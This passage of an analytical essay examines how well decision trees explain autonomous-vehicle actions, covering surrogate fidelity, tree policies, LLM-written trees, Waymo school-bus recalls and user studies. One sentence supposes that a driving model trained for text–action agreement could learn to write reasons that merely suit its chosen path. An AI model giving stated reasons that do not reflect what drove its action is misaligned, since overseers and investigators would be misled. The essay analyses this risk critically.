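where x is a scene picked at random from those the car meets, T(x) is the tree's action and S(x) is the system's. Faithfulness is a stricter requirement. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the action. When the tree and the system choose different actions, the tree's path can't explain what the car did, so the share of faithful explanations can't be higher than F. It can be much lower.

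Suppose a car knows where to stop because its software looks up stop signs in a stored map. Researchers who don't know this train a tree on labelled camera images, and the tree learns to output "stop" when a stop sign is visible. They then compare the two on 1,000 approaches to junctions:

| Sign visible? | Sign on the map? | Approaches | Tree's action | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 500 | Stop | Stop |
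| No | No | 480 | Move | Move |
| Yes | No | 20 | Stop | Move |

The tree's fidelity is 98%, but its explanation "The car stopped because there is a stop sign ahead" is wrong about the cause all 500 times. The car would still have stopped if the sign had been removed the night before. The 20 disagreements occurred at newly installed signs, which the car drives past without stopping. An engineer who had read the 500 explanations would have expected it to stop there.

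Fidelity also depends on which scenes the researchers test. If they had left out the new signs, fidelity would have been 100%, but the same 500 explanations would still have been wrong.

### Why the Oxford explanations are "approximate"

Omeiza calls his explanations "approximate" because they are not guaranteed to be faithful, which he lists as a limitation of his thesis. He also anticipates the objection that the explanations are of the driving instructor's decisions instead of a vehicle's, and says that a human's decisions are in theory impossible to explain.

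He could measure the forest's agreement only with the instructor. The forest predicted the instructor's action correctly in 75% of 551 test frames, and did better on stops and moves than on lane changes. In the remaining quarter, it would have explained an action that the car was not taking.

Two features of this test make the 75% hard to interpret. Omeiza selected the frames to get a more even mix of actions, but ordinary London driving is mostly stops and moves, so the forest might do better there. He also assigned frames to the training and test sets at random. Each recorded action supplied several frames per second for two to four seconds, so nearly identical frames of the same stop could have ended up in both sets. The forest may therefore do worse on streets that aren't in its training data.

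Omeiza writes in his thesis that explanations can help incident investigators when they are comprehensive and "their correctness and faithfulness can be guaranteed". His own explanations don't meet that condition, and he offers them to passengers instead.

### Testing the reply

Omeiza replies that autonomous vehicles often learn from human driving too, and under the same rules. But two models that learn from the same driver can still disagree. Suppose an autonomous vehicle matches the instructor in 90% of frames and the forest matches him in 75%. If they make their mistakes in different frames, they agree only 65% of the time. Even if the forest also makes every mistake the vehicle makes, they agree 85% of the time. And even when they agree, they may rely on different things, like the tree and the car at the stop signs.

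Some driving systems learn without a human teacher. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. The car gained 100 points for reaching its destination and lost 200 for leaving the road or colliding. Along the way, it scored better for moving along its lane than for drifting across it. There would be little reason to trust a forest trained on a London driving instructor to explain that car's actions.

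The argument from shared rules is even weaker. Road rules exclude some actions but usually leave several lawful ones, and they don't determine how a driver recognises the situation. Two systems can stop lawfully at a junction, one reacting to the red light and the other to the queue. The forest's inputs included no road rules, although Omeiza argues that his explainer bases its explanations on the shared rules.

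An autonomous vehicle would allow a much better test, because engineers can rerun its software on an altered scene. In earlier work described by Atakishiyev and colleagues, Li and co-authors removed a pedestrian from an image of a junction, and the driving model's command changed from "stop" to "go". This is direct evidence that the pedestrian affected the model's command. Omeiza cites this line of research as a starting point for his scene tree. But he couldn't have used the test to check the forest's explanations, because nobody can return the instructor to the same scene with one pedestrian removed.

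### Extracting a tree that can take over

A tree policy gives the driving system's real reasons because the tree itself chooses the vehicle's actions. Such a tree is hard to train, though, because standard tree-learning algorithms need examples labelled with the right action, and whether an action was right may become clear only many steps later.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, get the labels from a neural network that already performs the task well. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after action a in situation s. It works as follows:

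1. The network performs the task several times, and the program records the situations it meets.
2. The program labels each situation with the network's action and adds it to a growing dataset.
3. It draws a training sample from the dataset, favouring situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. It trains a decision tree on that sample.
5. The new tree performs the task, and the program again labels the situations with the action the network would have chosen.
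6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 a set number of times and keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 5 matters because a tree that makes small mistakes gets into situations that the network would have avoided. If the tree drifts towards the kerb, it needs examples of how to get back, and recordings of the network's own driving may contain none.

The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

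where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network stays in control, and the second term is the reward after the worst available action. On an empty road the worst action might cost 2 points, while in front of a crossing pedestrian it might cost 200. The program would then be 100 times as likely to draw the scene with the pedestrian.

This weighting addresses another problem with fidelity. Bastani and colleagues prove that an imitator that agrees with the expert more often can be far worse at the task. Their example is an abstract chain of situations, but a motorway journey is similar. If the expert drives straight on 99 times and then takes an exit, an imitator that always drives straight on agrees with the expert 99% of the time but never reaches the destination.

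The published results are for games and simulated machines. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score using measurements such as the ball's position and speed. DAgger, an older method that uses the same loop but ignores how serious each mistake is, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A three-node tree, which a person could read at a glance, could balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189) and had 9,757 nodes, more than anyone would read from end to end.

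*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly when no tree can approximate that network well. This could easily happen if the network's driving decisions depend on subtle combinations of many inputs.

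### A failure that only the tree had

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can prove properties of them. For a simplified Pong, VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that never lost in testing. The researchers then wrote the tree and the game's physics as one logical formula and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose.

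The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that led to a safer action in such cases. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses under the model's assumptions. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original neural network did not have this failure, though the researchers could not rule out others. If the network had kept playing and the tree had been used only to explain it, the solver would have found a fault only in the explanation, and the proof about the repaired tree would not have applied to the network. Likewise, a safety proof for a surrogate tree doesn't cover the system that steers the car.

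### Trees trained directly on driving tasks

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) train a tree policy by reinforcement learning from the start, instead of training it to imitate a network. Reinforcement learning usually improves a model through many small adjustments, which is difficult with yes-or-no tests because a slight change in a test often doesn't change the answer.

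Earlier researchers avoided this problem with "soft" trees, in which each test combines all the inputs and a scene goes partly down both branches. After training, they converted the soft tests into ordinary ones so that people could read the tree. Paleja and colleagues instead convert the tests during training, every time the tree chooses an action, and use the soft version only to calculate the adjustments. The tree whose actions are rewarded in training is therefore the same one that people read afterwards.

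The paper illustrates this with a single node that has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with weights of 2 and 1. The program keeps only the input with the larger weight and subtracts a constant of 1, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Because the result is positive, the scene takes the "yes" branch. The readable form of this test is "x₁ is greater than 0.5".

Converting a soft tree into a more readable form after training can make it drive much worse. In a task where the car had to stay in a curving lane, a soft tree scored about 465 points, while the same kind of tree scored about −43,500 after conversion. Surrogate trees carry a similar risk, because simplifying a model to make it readable can also change its behavior considerably.

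The leaves of these trees contain short formulas because steering and acceleration take continuous values. A leaf might set the acceleration to half the difference between the speed of the car ahead and the ego vehicle's speed. The designer limits how many inputs each formula may use.

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on lane keeping and on three traffic tasks. In the traffic tasks, the policy controlled a car among simulated human drivers and had to keep traffic flowing smoothly on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure of eight. The table shows average rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

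| What drives the car | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted once to a network's actions | −359.0 | 123.2 | 503.2 | 831.1 |
| Tree trained to imitate the network with DAgger | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Directly trained tree, two inputs per formula | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
| Large neural network | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

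The directly trained trees performed about as well as the large networks, though they had only 16 leaves and at most 205 adjustable numbers, compared with about 70,000 to 83,000 in the networks. On the multi-lane ring, the tree beat the best of three networks by only about 3%. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 33%, compares the tree with the average of the three, one of which did very badly. On the figure of eight, the DAgger tree did slightly better than both the directly trained tree and the network it had imitated.

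A tree policy can therefore be good without being trained directly. Faithfulness depends on whether the tree controls the vehicle, however it was trained.

These tasks were small. The simulator supplied measurements such as vehicle positions and speeds, and there were no pedestrians, traffic lights or road rules. The researchers also demonstrated a tree on physical robots in a 14-car driving scenario. A follow-up, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), adds more driving tasks, including two with realistic lane layouts. It acknowledges that harder environments may need larger trees, and that an output such as a steering angle may mean little to an ordinary user.

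A passenger would therefore need a program to turn "steering angle −0.04" into "The car is moving left to pass the van." That program could state the wrong purpose even though the tree's path is exact. If the tree chose between high-level actions such as "stop" and "change lane" and left the steering to a conventional controller, its output would need less translation.

### Trees that predict where other vehicles are going

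A tree can also do one job within a larger driving system. *GRIT* (2021) uses decision trees to recognise the goals of other vehicles, such as which exit a driver is heading for. The trees learn from recorded vehicle movements, and the paper reports high accuracy and fast predictions in four scenarios from two datasets.

A solver can check trees like these much as it can check the Pong tree. For example, engineers might require that when an oncoming car slows down before a side road, the tree never lowers its estimate of how likely the car is to turn into that road. The solver would search all possible inputs for an exception, whereas a road test covers only the situations that arise during the test.

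Suppose the autonomous vehicle waits at a junction because it expects an oncoming car to turn across its path. The tree's decision path gives the exact reason for that prediction, for example that the oncoming car was slowing down and close to the centre line. The reason for waiting has to come from the planner, which may have weighed the prediction against other factors, so the tree's explanation is faithful to only one step of the decision.

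*GRIT* trained and tested its trees on fixed locations. For open roads, it suggests training one tree for each type of goal and generating the possible goals as the car drives.

### The dispute over surrogate models

Paleja and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model can do harm. They may be inaccurate, or accurate only for scenes close to the one explained, and people may draw false conclusions from them. Because a misunderstanding in driving could cause a collision, Paleja and colleagues want a model that people can inspect as a whole before deployment.

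Surrogates are practical because they work with whatever system is already in the car. An accident investigator can't replace a neural network with a tree after a crash, and a manufacturer wouldn't replace it beforehand if the tree drove worse.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, go further and dispute that a surrogate has to be approximate, in reply to a 2019 critique by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Their method explains how a model classifies a single image. It divides the image into segments, hides different combinations of them, runs the original model on each altered image and fits a small tree to the results. They start from a standard measure of the mismatch between the two models:

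L = Σ ω(x) (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ ω(x)

where f(x) is the original model's output for altered image x, g(x) is the surrogate's, and ω(x) is larger for images with fewer hidden segments. Under certain conditions, they claim, the mismatch is zero. This is less surprising than it sounds. An image with eight segments has only 2⁸ = 256 combinations of hidden and visible segments, and a tree can have a separate leaf for each.

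Agreement on altered images is stronger evidence than agreement on recorded drives, because each altered image tests how the system itself responds to a change. If researchers hid the stop sign from the car that relies on a map, the car would still stop, and the tree would then show that the sign made no difference. The map could not appear in the tree as the cause, since it isn't part of the image, but the tree would no longer give a false reason.

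The program can try only a sample of the possible experiments, because 20 segments give more than a million combinations of hidden and visible segments. Hiding a segment is also difficult. Sokol and Flach point out that filling a small segment with its average colour can leave enough information for the model to recognise it. A red traffic light filled with its average colour would still be a red patch, and filling it with green might make the car drive off.

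The critics are right that high fidelity on recordings is not enough. But a surrogate explanation of a neural network's driving deserves some trust if engineers have altered the scene, rerun the real software and found that its action changed as the explanation implied. A tree policy is preferable where it drives well enough, because nobody has to run these experiments to find out which conditions produced its action. The evidence from Pong and ring roads doesn't establish that a tree can drive well enough in a city.

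### Driving models that write their own reasons

Some recent driving models produce both the action and the explanation, so the explanation doesn't come from a stand-in. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), for example, generates its reasoning as text before it outputs a path for the car. But a network can produce a sensible reason even when other factors determine the path.

In the 2023 work by Atakishiyev and colleagues, by comparison, the explainer was a separate model. It received an image and a question such as "Why is the car turning to the left?" and predicted the answer. The researchers wrote the training answers by hand for 250 frames from the simulated drives. For a left turn at a T-junction, the answer was that there was no obstacle on the right and the car could turn safely.

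That is very unlikely to be why the driving program turned left. Its inputs, as the paper describes them, were points along a planned route and the car's own speed, heading and position in the lane, none of which shows whether there is an obstacle on the right. The car turned left because a route planner had already set a route that went left. The written answer gives a reason that an onlooker might infer, which is the weakness Omeiza saw in networks trained on captions.

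The scoring could not have exposed this. There were five kinds of action, each with one question and one correct answer, and the question already named the action, so a list of five stock answers would have scored perfectly without any image.

When one model produces both the text and the path, evaluators can at least check that the two agree. A program converts the path into an action, such as "stop" if the speed falls to zero, and compares it with the action in the text. The score is the share of scenes in which the two actions match. This check catches cases where the action in the text is "stop" but the path continues at 30 mph.

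Like fidelity, however, this score compares only actions. "Stopping for the pedestrian" matches a stop even if the network braked for the queue behind her. Rewarding a model for agreement during training could make the problem harder to detect, because the model might learn to write whatever text suits a path it was going to choose anyway. One of the 2026 explainers must cite objects from the scene data, but citing the pedestrian proves only that the perception system detected her, not that she affected the path.

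Two experiments would provide better evidence. Engineers could keep the scene the same but edit the text, replacing "a pedestrian is crossing" with "the road is clear" before the model generates the path. If the car still stops, the original sentence did not make it stop. They could also remove the pedestrian from the scene and rerun the model. If the car still stops, the pedestrian was not necessary for the stop, although she might have been one of two sufficient reasons.

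If the car in the first experiment had driven on after the edit, this would have shown that its path depends on its stated reasons, but the car would also have driven at a pedestrian because of a false sentence. A safe car should let its cameras overrule the text, so the text cannot be the whole reason for what it does.

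## Rare scenarios and the size of the tree

A decision tree sends every scene to one of its leaves, including scenes unlike anything in the recordings. In the earlier example, 3 was the code for a moving vehicle. If an ambulance had the code 9, it would pass the test "above 2.5" and the tree would treat it as ordinary traffic. To treat it differently, the tree needs another branch, either learned from examples or written by hand. Rare scenes like this are worth covering because the Oxford group's user study found that the type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions.

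### What each extra condition costs

A tree with d tests on every path has up to 2ᵈ leaves. If n training examples spread evenly over them, each leaf gets n / 2ᵈ. Omeiza and colleagues trained their forest on 80% of 2,755 frames, or 2,204, which gives these averages:

| Tests per path | Maximum number of leaves | Training frames per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 276 |
| 5 | 32 | 69 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 |
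| 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.5 |

With ten tests, the program bases each explanation on about two frames. Each test can also make the explanation longer. An explanation from the five-column Oxford table has at most five conditions, but with 24 columns for six nearby objects, ten tests could produce ten conditions.

Real trees don't divide their examples evenly, and a test for something rare divides them very unevenly. Suppose five of the 2,204 training frames contain an ambulance and the driver stopped in all five. A test for an ambulance would reduce the entropy of the whole set by only about 0.004 bits, whereas the red-light test in the first worked example removed 0.55 bits. The learning algorithm will therefore choose almost any other test first. If the designer has limited the tree's depth to keep explanations short, the algorithm may reach that limit without ever testing for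 an ambulance.

### How often a rare event is missing

The SAX recordings contain 811 actions. If an event accompanies a share p of all actions, and the actions are independent, the chance that n recorded actions don't include it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an event occurs once in 1,000 actions, the chance that it never appears in 811 recorded actions is 0.999⁸¹¹, or about 44%. The chance that it appears exactly once is 36%. The recordings would therefore contain two or more examples only about one time in five.

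| Event occurs once in | Chance that 811 actions miss it | Actions needed for a 95% chance of one example | Hours of driving at the SAX rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions | 0.03% | 298 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 actions | 44% | 2,994 | 35 |
| 10,000 actions | 92% | about 30,000 | 351 |
| 100,000 actions | 99% | about 300,000 | 3,508 |

The hours are rough estimates because the annotators marked eventful moments and skipped uneventful ones. The actions are not fully independent, because one set of roadworks can affect ten manoeuvres in a row and give the tree ten examples of a single situation.

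A combination of conditions is rarer than each condition alone. If an ambulance appears once in 1,000 actions and a fifth of those encounters happen at a red light, the combination occurs once in 5,000 actions, and a set of 811 actions has an 85% chance of containing no examples of it. In this situation, a car should make way only as far as the red light allows, so an explainer that has learned about ambulances and red lights separately could easily get it wrong.

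Emergency vehicles account for 80 of the 35,729 boxes in SAX, or 0.2%. There were fewer encounters than boxes, because Omeiza took six frames per second from clips of two to four seconds. One ambulance in view for a whole clip can account for 12 to 24 boxes, so four to seven such clips could produce all 80. The count also doesn't distinguish a parked ambulance from one on an emergency call.

### What the 2022 forest had to learn from

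After Omeiza had evened out the mix of actions, he had these frames to train and test the forest:

| Action | Frames in the table | Frames in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 800 | 147 |
| Move | 900 | 191 |
| Change lane right | 483 | 105 |
| Change lane left | 572 | 108 |

The forest scored 75% on the test frames, well above the 35% that always predicting "move" would have scored. It did worse on lane changes than on stops and moves, so its accuracy on lane changes was below 75%. That accuracy was at least about 35%, because the forest got about 413 frames right and only 338 frames were stops or moves, so at least 75 of the correct frames were lane changes.

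The explanations followed the same pattern. Of the 20 drivers who rated them, an average of 14 judged the "why" explanations for stops correct, but only 2.3 judged those for right lane changes correct. If the forest does poorly on ordinary maneuvers like lane changes, there is little reason to expect a good explanation of a rare event, such as an ambulance coming the wrong way down the street.

Even the 75% is probably too high, because the random split is likely to have put near-identical frames of the same manoeuvre in both the training and test sets. The three hours of video the researchers studied closely contained 31 right lane changes. At that rate, the full 9.5 hours would contain about 100, so the 483 frames would show each manoeuvre about five times. For each test frame, the chance that at least one of the other four frames of the same manoeuvre is in the training set would be 1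 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The benefit to the score is an inference from how Omeiza split the data, and its size can't be determined from the published figure. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other would remove most of it.

Omeiza blames the weak results on the small dataset, especially for lane changes, and suggests adding more examples of the rarer actions and more inputs for fixed objects. More inputs would help with scenes like the lane that ran into roadside buildings, but would also require more examples. The training set could contain at most about 2% of the 100,000 possible rows in the earlier estimate, and a sixth column with ten possible entries would raise that total to a million.

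### Leaf entropy as a warning

Omeiza and colleagues report the leaf entropy with each explanation as a measure of certainty. Their examples suggest that this measure would often fail in its natural use, which is to warn a passenger or investigator when to distrust an explanation.

Suppose the program flags an explanation as doubtful when its entropy is above the median of 0.95 bits. In the scene where the forest mistook a right lane change for "move", the entropy was 0.83, so the program would present the explanation as one of its more reliable ones. The researchers point out that this was the highest entropy among their four sample scenes, but a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag more than half of all explanations. No threshold could flag the explanation that the car moved left because it was about to move right, since its entropy was zero.

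They also compared the low-entropy and high-entropy explanations separately with the reference sentences. If high entropy were a good warning, the low-entropy explanations should score higher. The scores below measure word overlap (BLEU) on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | Entropy up to 0.95 | Entropy above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| Move | 0.537 | 0.693 |
| Change lane right | 0.594 | 0.348 |
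| Change lane left | 0.498 | 0.568 |

The high-entropy explanations were closer to the reference for moves and left lane changes, and a second measure of overlap showed the same pattern. Omeiza and colleagues describe a slight improvement at lower entropy, but it depends on right lane changes. Without them, the average is 0.56 for low entropy and 0.61 for high.

Entropy fails as a warning partly because it measures how much the examples in a leaf disagree, not how many there are. A leaf with one example always has an entropy of zero. Suppose drivers in a certain situation stop 80% of the time and move 20% of the time, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the leaf has only three examples, the chance that all three agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so about half of such leaves would have zero entropy. Making the tree deeper produces more of these small leaves, so the program reports more certainty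 when it has fewer examples behind each decision.

The number of examples would be a useful addition. If n independent examples in a leaf all have the same action, the 95% upper limit on the share of such situations that call for a different one is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 1% for 300 examples, about 10% for 30, and 63% for three. Each separate manoeuvre should count as one example, because twenty frames of the same lane change are much closer to one example than to twenty.

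High entropy often means that drivers did different things in scenes that the table records identically, perhaps because it has no column for distance. A program can reasonably hedge an explanation with high entropy, but it shouldn't present an explanation as reliable just because the entropy is low.

### Fallback rules and abstaining

Coverage is the share of situations in which the tree gives both a correct action and a correct explanation. If p is the share with a correct action, and q is the share of those that also have a correct explanation, then coverage is pq. The forest's p is 0.75, so if q were 0.8, coverage would be 60%.

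Omeiza's fallback in the simulator, hand-written rules for scenes where the forest predicted the wrong action, can raise this figure. If the rules give a correct explanation in a share r of those scenes, coverage becomes

C = pq + (1 − p)r

With an r of 0.6, it rises from 60% to 75%. Even perfect rules would only raise it to 85%, because the program never uses them when the forest predicts the right action for the wrong reason. For example, the fallback would not have replaced the odd explanation about moving left in order to move right, because the forest's prediction was correct.

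The simulator also made the rules easier to write. Omeiza based them on the simulation's own logic, and a simulator has a ground-truth record of every object in the scene. A real car could also detect a wrong prediction, but it has only its perception system's estimate of the scene. If a neural network is driving, nobody can copy the rules from its code, so anyone writing them by hand would have to make a careful guess from the car's behaviour.

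The explainer could also abstain, but if it did so whenever the entropy was above 0.95, it would give no explanation about half the time and still give both of the bad explanations described above. It would do better to abstain when the leaf has too few separate manoeuvres, when the combination of entries never occurred in training, or when the perception system has detected something that has no column. It could still tell the passenger what is known: "The car has stopped. There is an emergency vehicle nearby, but no reliable explanation is available." This answer is disappointing in the scenes where people most want an explanation, but it is better than a confident explanation that cites a green light.

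Abstaining is harder for a tree policy, because a moving car always needs an action. The car can slow down or stop and then ask a person for help, but slowing down or stopping isn't safe everywhere.

### Trees written by a language model

A designer can also add a branch after each failure, as the researchers did when they repaired the Pong tree. A hand-written branch doesn't depend on how often the event appears in recordings, so it avoids the problem of the test that removes only 0.004 bits. Writing the branches for a whole city would take a lot of work, but language models may be able to do much of it.

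Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, use a language model to write and revise a tree policy for motorway driving. It works in a loop:

1. A planner module receives a description of the road, the driving rules and the desired style, and writes a set of tactics in ordinary language. Each tactic has a condition for its use and a priority.
2. A coder module turns the tactics into a decision tree in Python.
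3. The tree drives a simulated car.
4. After a collision, a summariser module receives the recent movements of all the vehicles and works out whether the fault lies in the tactics or in the code.
5. The planner or coder revises its work, and the loop starts again.

The language model is used only before the car drives. The tree then makes each decision in less than a millionth of a second. DiLu, which calls a language model for every decision, needed 12 to 14 seconds each time, too slow to keep up in real time with the simulation's rate of one decision per second.

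Zeng and colleagues compared the tree with DiLu and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in 20 random scenarios at each of three traffic densities. The table shows the average number of seconds each one drove safely.

| Simulated motorway | PPO | DiLu | ADRD tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 |
| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 |

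The tree did best each time, but its lead over DiLu in the middle row is less than a second, which could easily be chance with 20 scenarios. In the densest traffic, it drove safely for less than 14 seconds on average. The simulation is harsh in that the car can't go slower than 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). It is otherwise very easy, because the tree receives exact positions and speeds and chooses among five actions, and there are no pedestrians, traffic lights or ambulances.

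The trees grew as the traffic got heavier. In a separate experiment with lighter traffic and an aggressive driving style, the tree had 49 nodes and a depth of 10 at a traffic density of 0.75, and 61 nodes and a depth of 12 at 1.00. At 1.25 it had just 65 nodes but a depth of 34. A fully branched tree of that depth would have about 17 billion leaves, so this one must be closer to a chain, in which each check either identifies a special case or leads to the next check.

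A chain keeps the tree small when covering rare cases, because each new exception adds one test instead of doubling the tree. But a scene that matches none of the exceptions goes through every test, so an explanation that lists its full path could include some thirty conditions that were false. The redundancy check of Izza and colleagues would remove many of them. The order of the tests also determines which special case takes priority when two apply at once, so adding a test near the top can change the car's behaviour in scenes it used to handle correctly.

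Because the tree is the policy that chooses the vehicle's actions, the path taken through it gives the real reason for each action. The planner's tactics are easier to read than the code, but the code may not match them, which is partly why the summariser exists. A program should therefore build the explanation from the code.

A language model can write a branch for an ambulance without a recording of one, which no learning algorithm could do from the London table. Nobody knows whether the branch works until an ambulance appears in a test. ADRD's summariser runs only after a collision, so it would never correct that branch if the simulator had no ambulances. It also wouldn't run after a mistake that broke the law without causing a collision.

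### The school-bus violations

Waymo's driverless taxis have made mistakes of exactly that kind by driving around stopped school buses. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). This rule is much simpler than the one about double white lines, and a designer could write it as a single branch.

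In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

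So the car had recognised enough of the scene to stop, but it misjudged whether it was in the way, and the software gave that judgement priority over the duty to wait. A tree policy would do the same if it tested "blocking a priority vehicle" before "school bus with stop signals on". Its explanation would be "The car moved because it was blocking a school bus, and cars should let priority vehicles through." That explanation would give the real reason for the action and cite a sensible principle, but the action would still be illegal.

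A surrogate tree would probably have hidden the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who put the number of school-bus encounters at thousands a week. The recall report lists 12 citations over about seven weeks. If a surrogate had learned from 14,000 encounters, 12 of them violations, its school-bus leaf would output "stop" with an entropy of about 0.01 bits. An engineer reading the tree would see a car that reliably obeys the rule.

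Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November so that the software no longer ranked moving out of the way above waiting for the bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions from the fault. But the violations continued, and the Austin school district's count rose from 20 by 1 December to 23 by late January, as CBS News and Blad report. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025.

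In one of the later Austin cases, a Waymo car asked for help and got a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the empty car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

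The car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Even a perfectly encoded rule would not have applied, because the entry for "signals active" was false. An explanation of the car's action should record where that entry came from: "The car moved because a remote assistant reported that the bus's signals were off." Without the source, an investigator might spend weeks looking for a fault in the cameras.

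Waymo also began collecting more examples. It told The Independent that it had met with the Austin school district about gathering data on the buses' light patterns. Collecting more data is a sensible response to a recognition problem, though it came after the failures.

Whether the software fix worked is still in dispute. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

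Other Waymo recalls involve similar problems. In a report on motorway construction zones, NHTSA (2026) lists two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. In a tree, the first would require reordering the tests, but reordering would not help with the second, which would require better perception or more examples.

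A Waymo recall in November 2026 concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of him. A table with one row per video frame would have the same weakness, because the officer would be in one row and missing from the next, and the tree would go back to following the traffic light. The table would need another column for the officer's last signal and how long ago he gave it.

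## What passengers and investigators learn from the explanations

The Oxford group tested driving explanations on people three times. In an online quiz, 101 people learned how an imaginary autonomous car behaves by reading explanations of its actions. Later, 20 drivers rated sentences generated from the random forest, and 39 people rode in a simulator while a voice explained the drive. Only the last two tests used computer-generated explanations, but unlike the quiz, they did not measure whether people understood.

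### A quiz about an imaginary car

Omeiza recruited the 101 participants in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned them at random to four groups. All four saw the same 24 scenes, each a short series of pictures showing a blue autonomous car, but each group read a different type of explanation in the captions ("why", "why not", "what if" or "what"). The cars drove on the right and some of the road signs were invented, to limit experienced British drivers' advantage.

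Omeiza wrote the captions by hand from templates. The "what" captions gave the action without a reason, and the what-if captions gave the outcome of an action. The templates for the other two groups depended on the type of scene:

| Scene | Why: "We did this because..." | Why not: "We couldn't do that because..." |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The circumstance and a road rule or sign | A road rule or sign, then the circumstance |
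| Near miss | The unexpected event and the offence against a rule | The unexpected event, then an emphatic statement of the rule |
| Collision | The unexpected event and the offence against a rule | Why the car was in the right, the unexpected event, why the car didn't adjust immediately, then an emphatic statement of the rule |
| Emergency vehicle | The circumstance and a justification | The circumstance and a justification |

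In one near miss, a green car pulls out of a side road in front of the blue one. The reader learns from the why-not caption that the blue car can't continue because a vehicle has unexpectedly blocked its path, and that vehicles on a side road must give way to those on the main road.

The participants then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. Ten questions asked who had or hadn't broken a road rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted the scene. Someone who guessed every answer would score 7.5 on average. Participants also rated the explanations they had read on a five-point scale.

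| Explanation | Participants | Mean quiz score out of 30 | Mean rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The why-not group scored significantly higher than the "what" and what-if groups, but a calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that its 2.4-point lead over the why group was not significant under the test Omeiza used. On the ten questions about who broke a rule, the why-not group did significantly better than all three other groups. The average for all participants on those questions was only 5.3 out of 10, so the result does not show that a caption enables ordinary people to assign blame reliably.

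### Was it the why-not form or the rule?

Unlike the other captions, the why-not captions had a template that ended with an emphatic statement of the road rule in near misses and collisions. Participants couldn't have known the invented signs beforehand, so a caption that taught more rules would help them in the quiz even if it didn't begin with "We couldn't". Omeiza also asked participants how much they agreed with the main rules in the scenes. The why-not group agreed most, and people who agreed more tended to score slightly higher in the quiz.

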